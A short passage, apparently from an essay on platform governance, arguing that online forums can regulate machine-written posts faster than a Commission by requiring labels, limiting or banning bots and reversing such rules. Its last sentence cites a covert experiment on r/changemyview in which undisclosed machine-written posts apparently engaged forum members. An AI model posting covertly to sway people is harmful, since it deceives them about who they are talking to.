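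Online communities can act sooner than the Commission because they don't have to prove harm to society first. A forum can require labels, limit machine-written posts or ban them, and reverse the decision a month later if members want the bots back. These rules are hard to enforce, as the covert experiment on r/changemyview showed.
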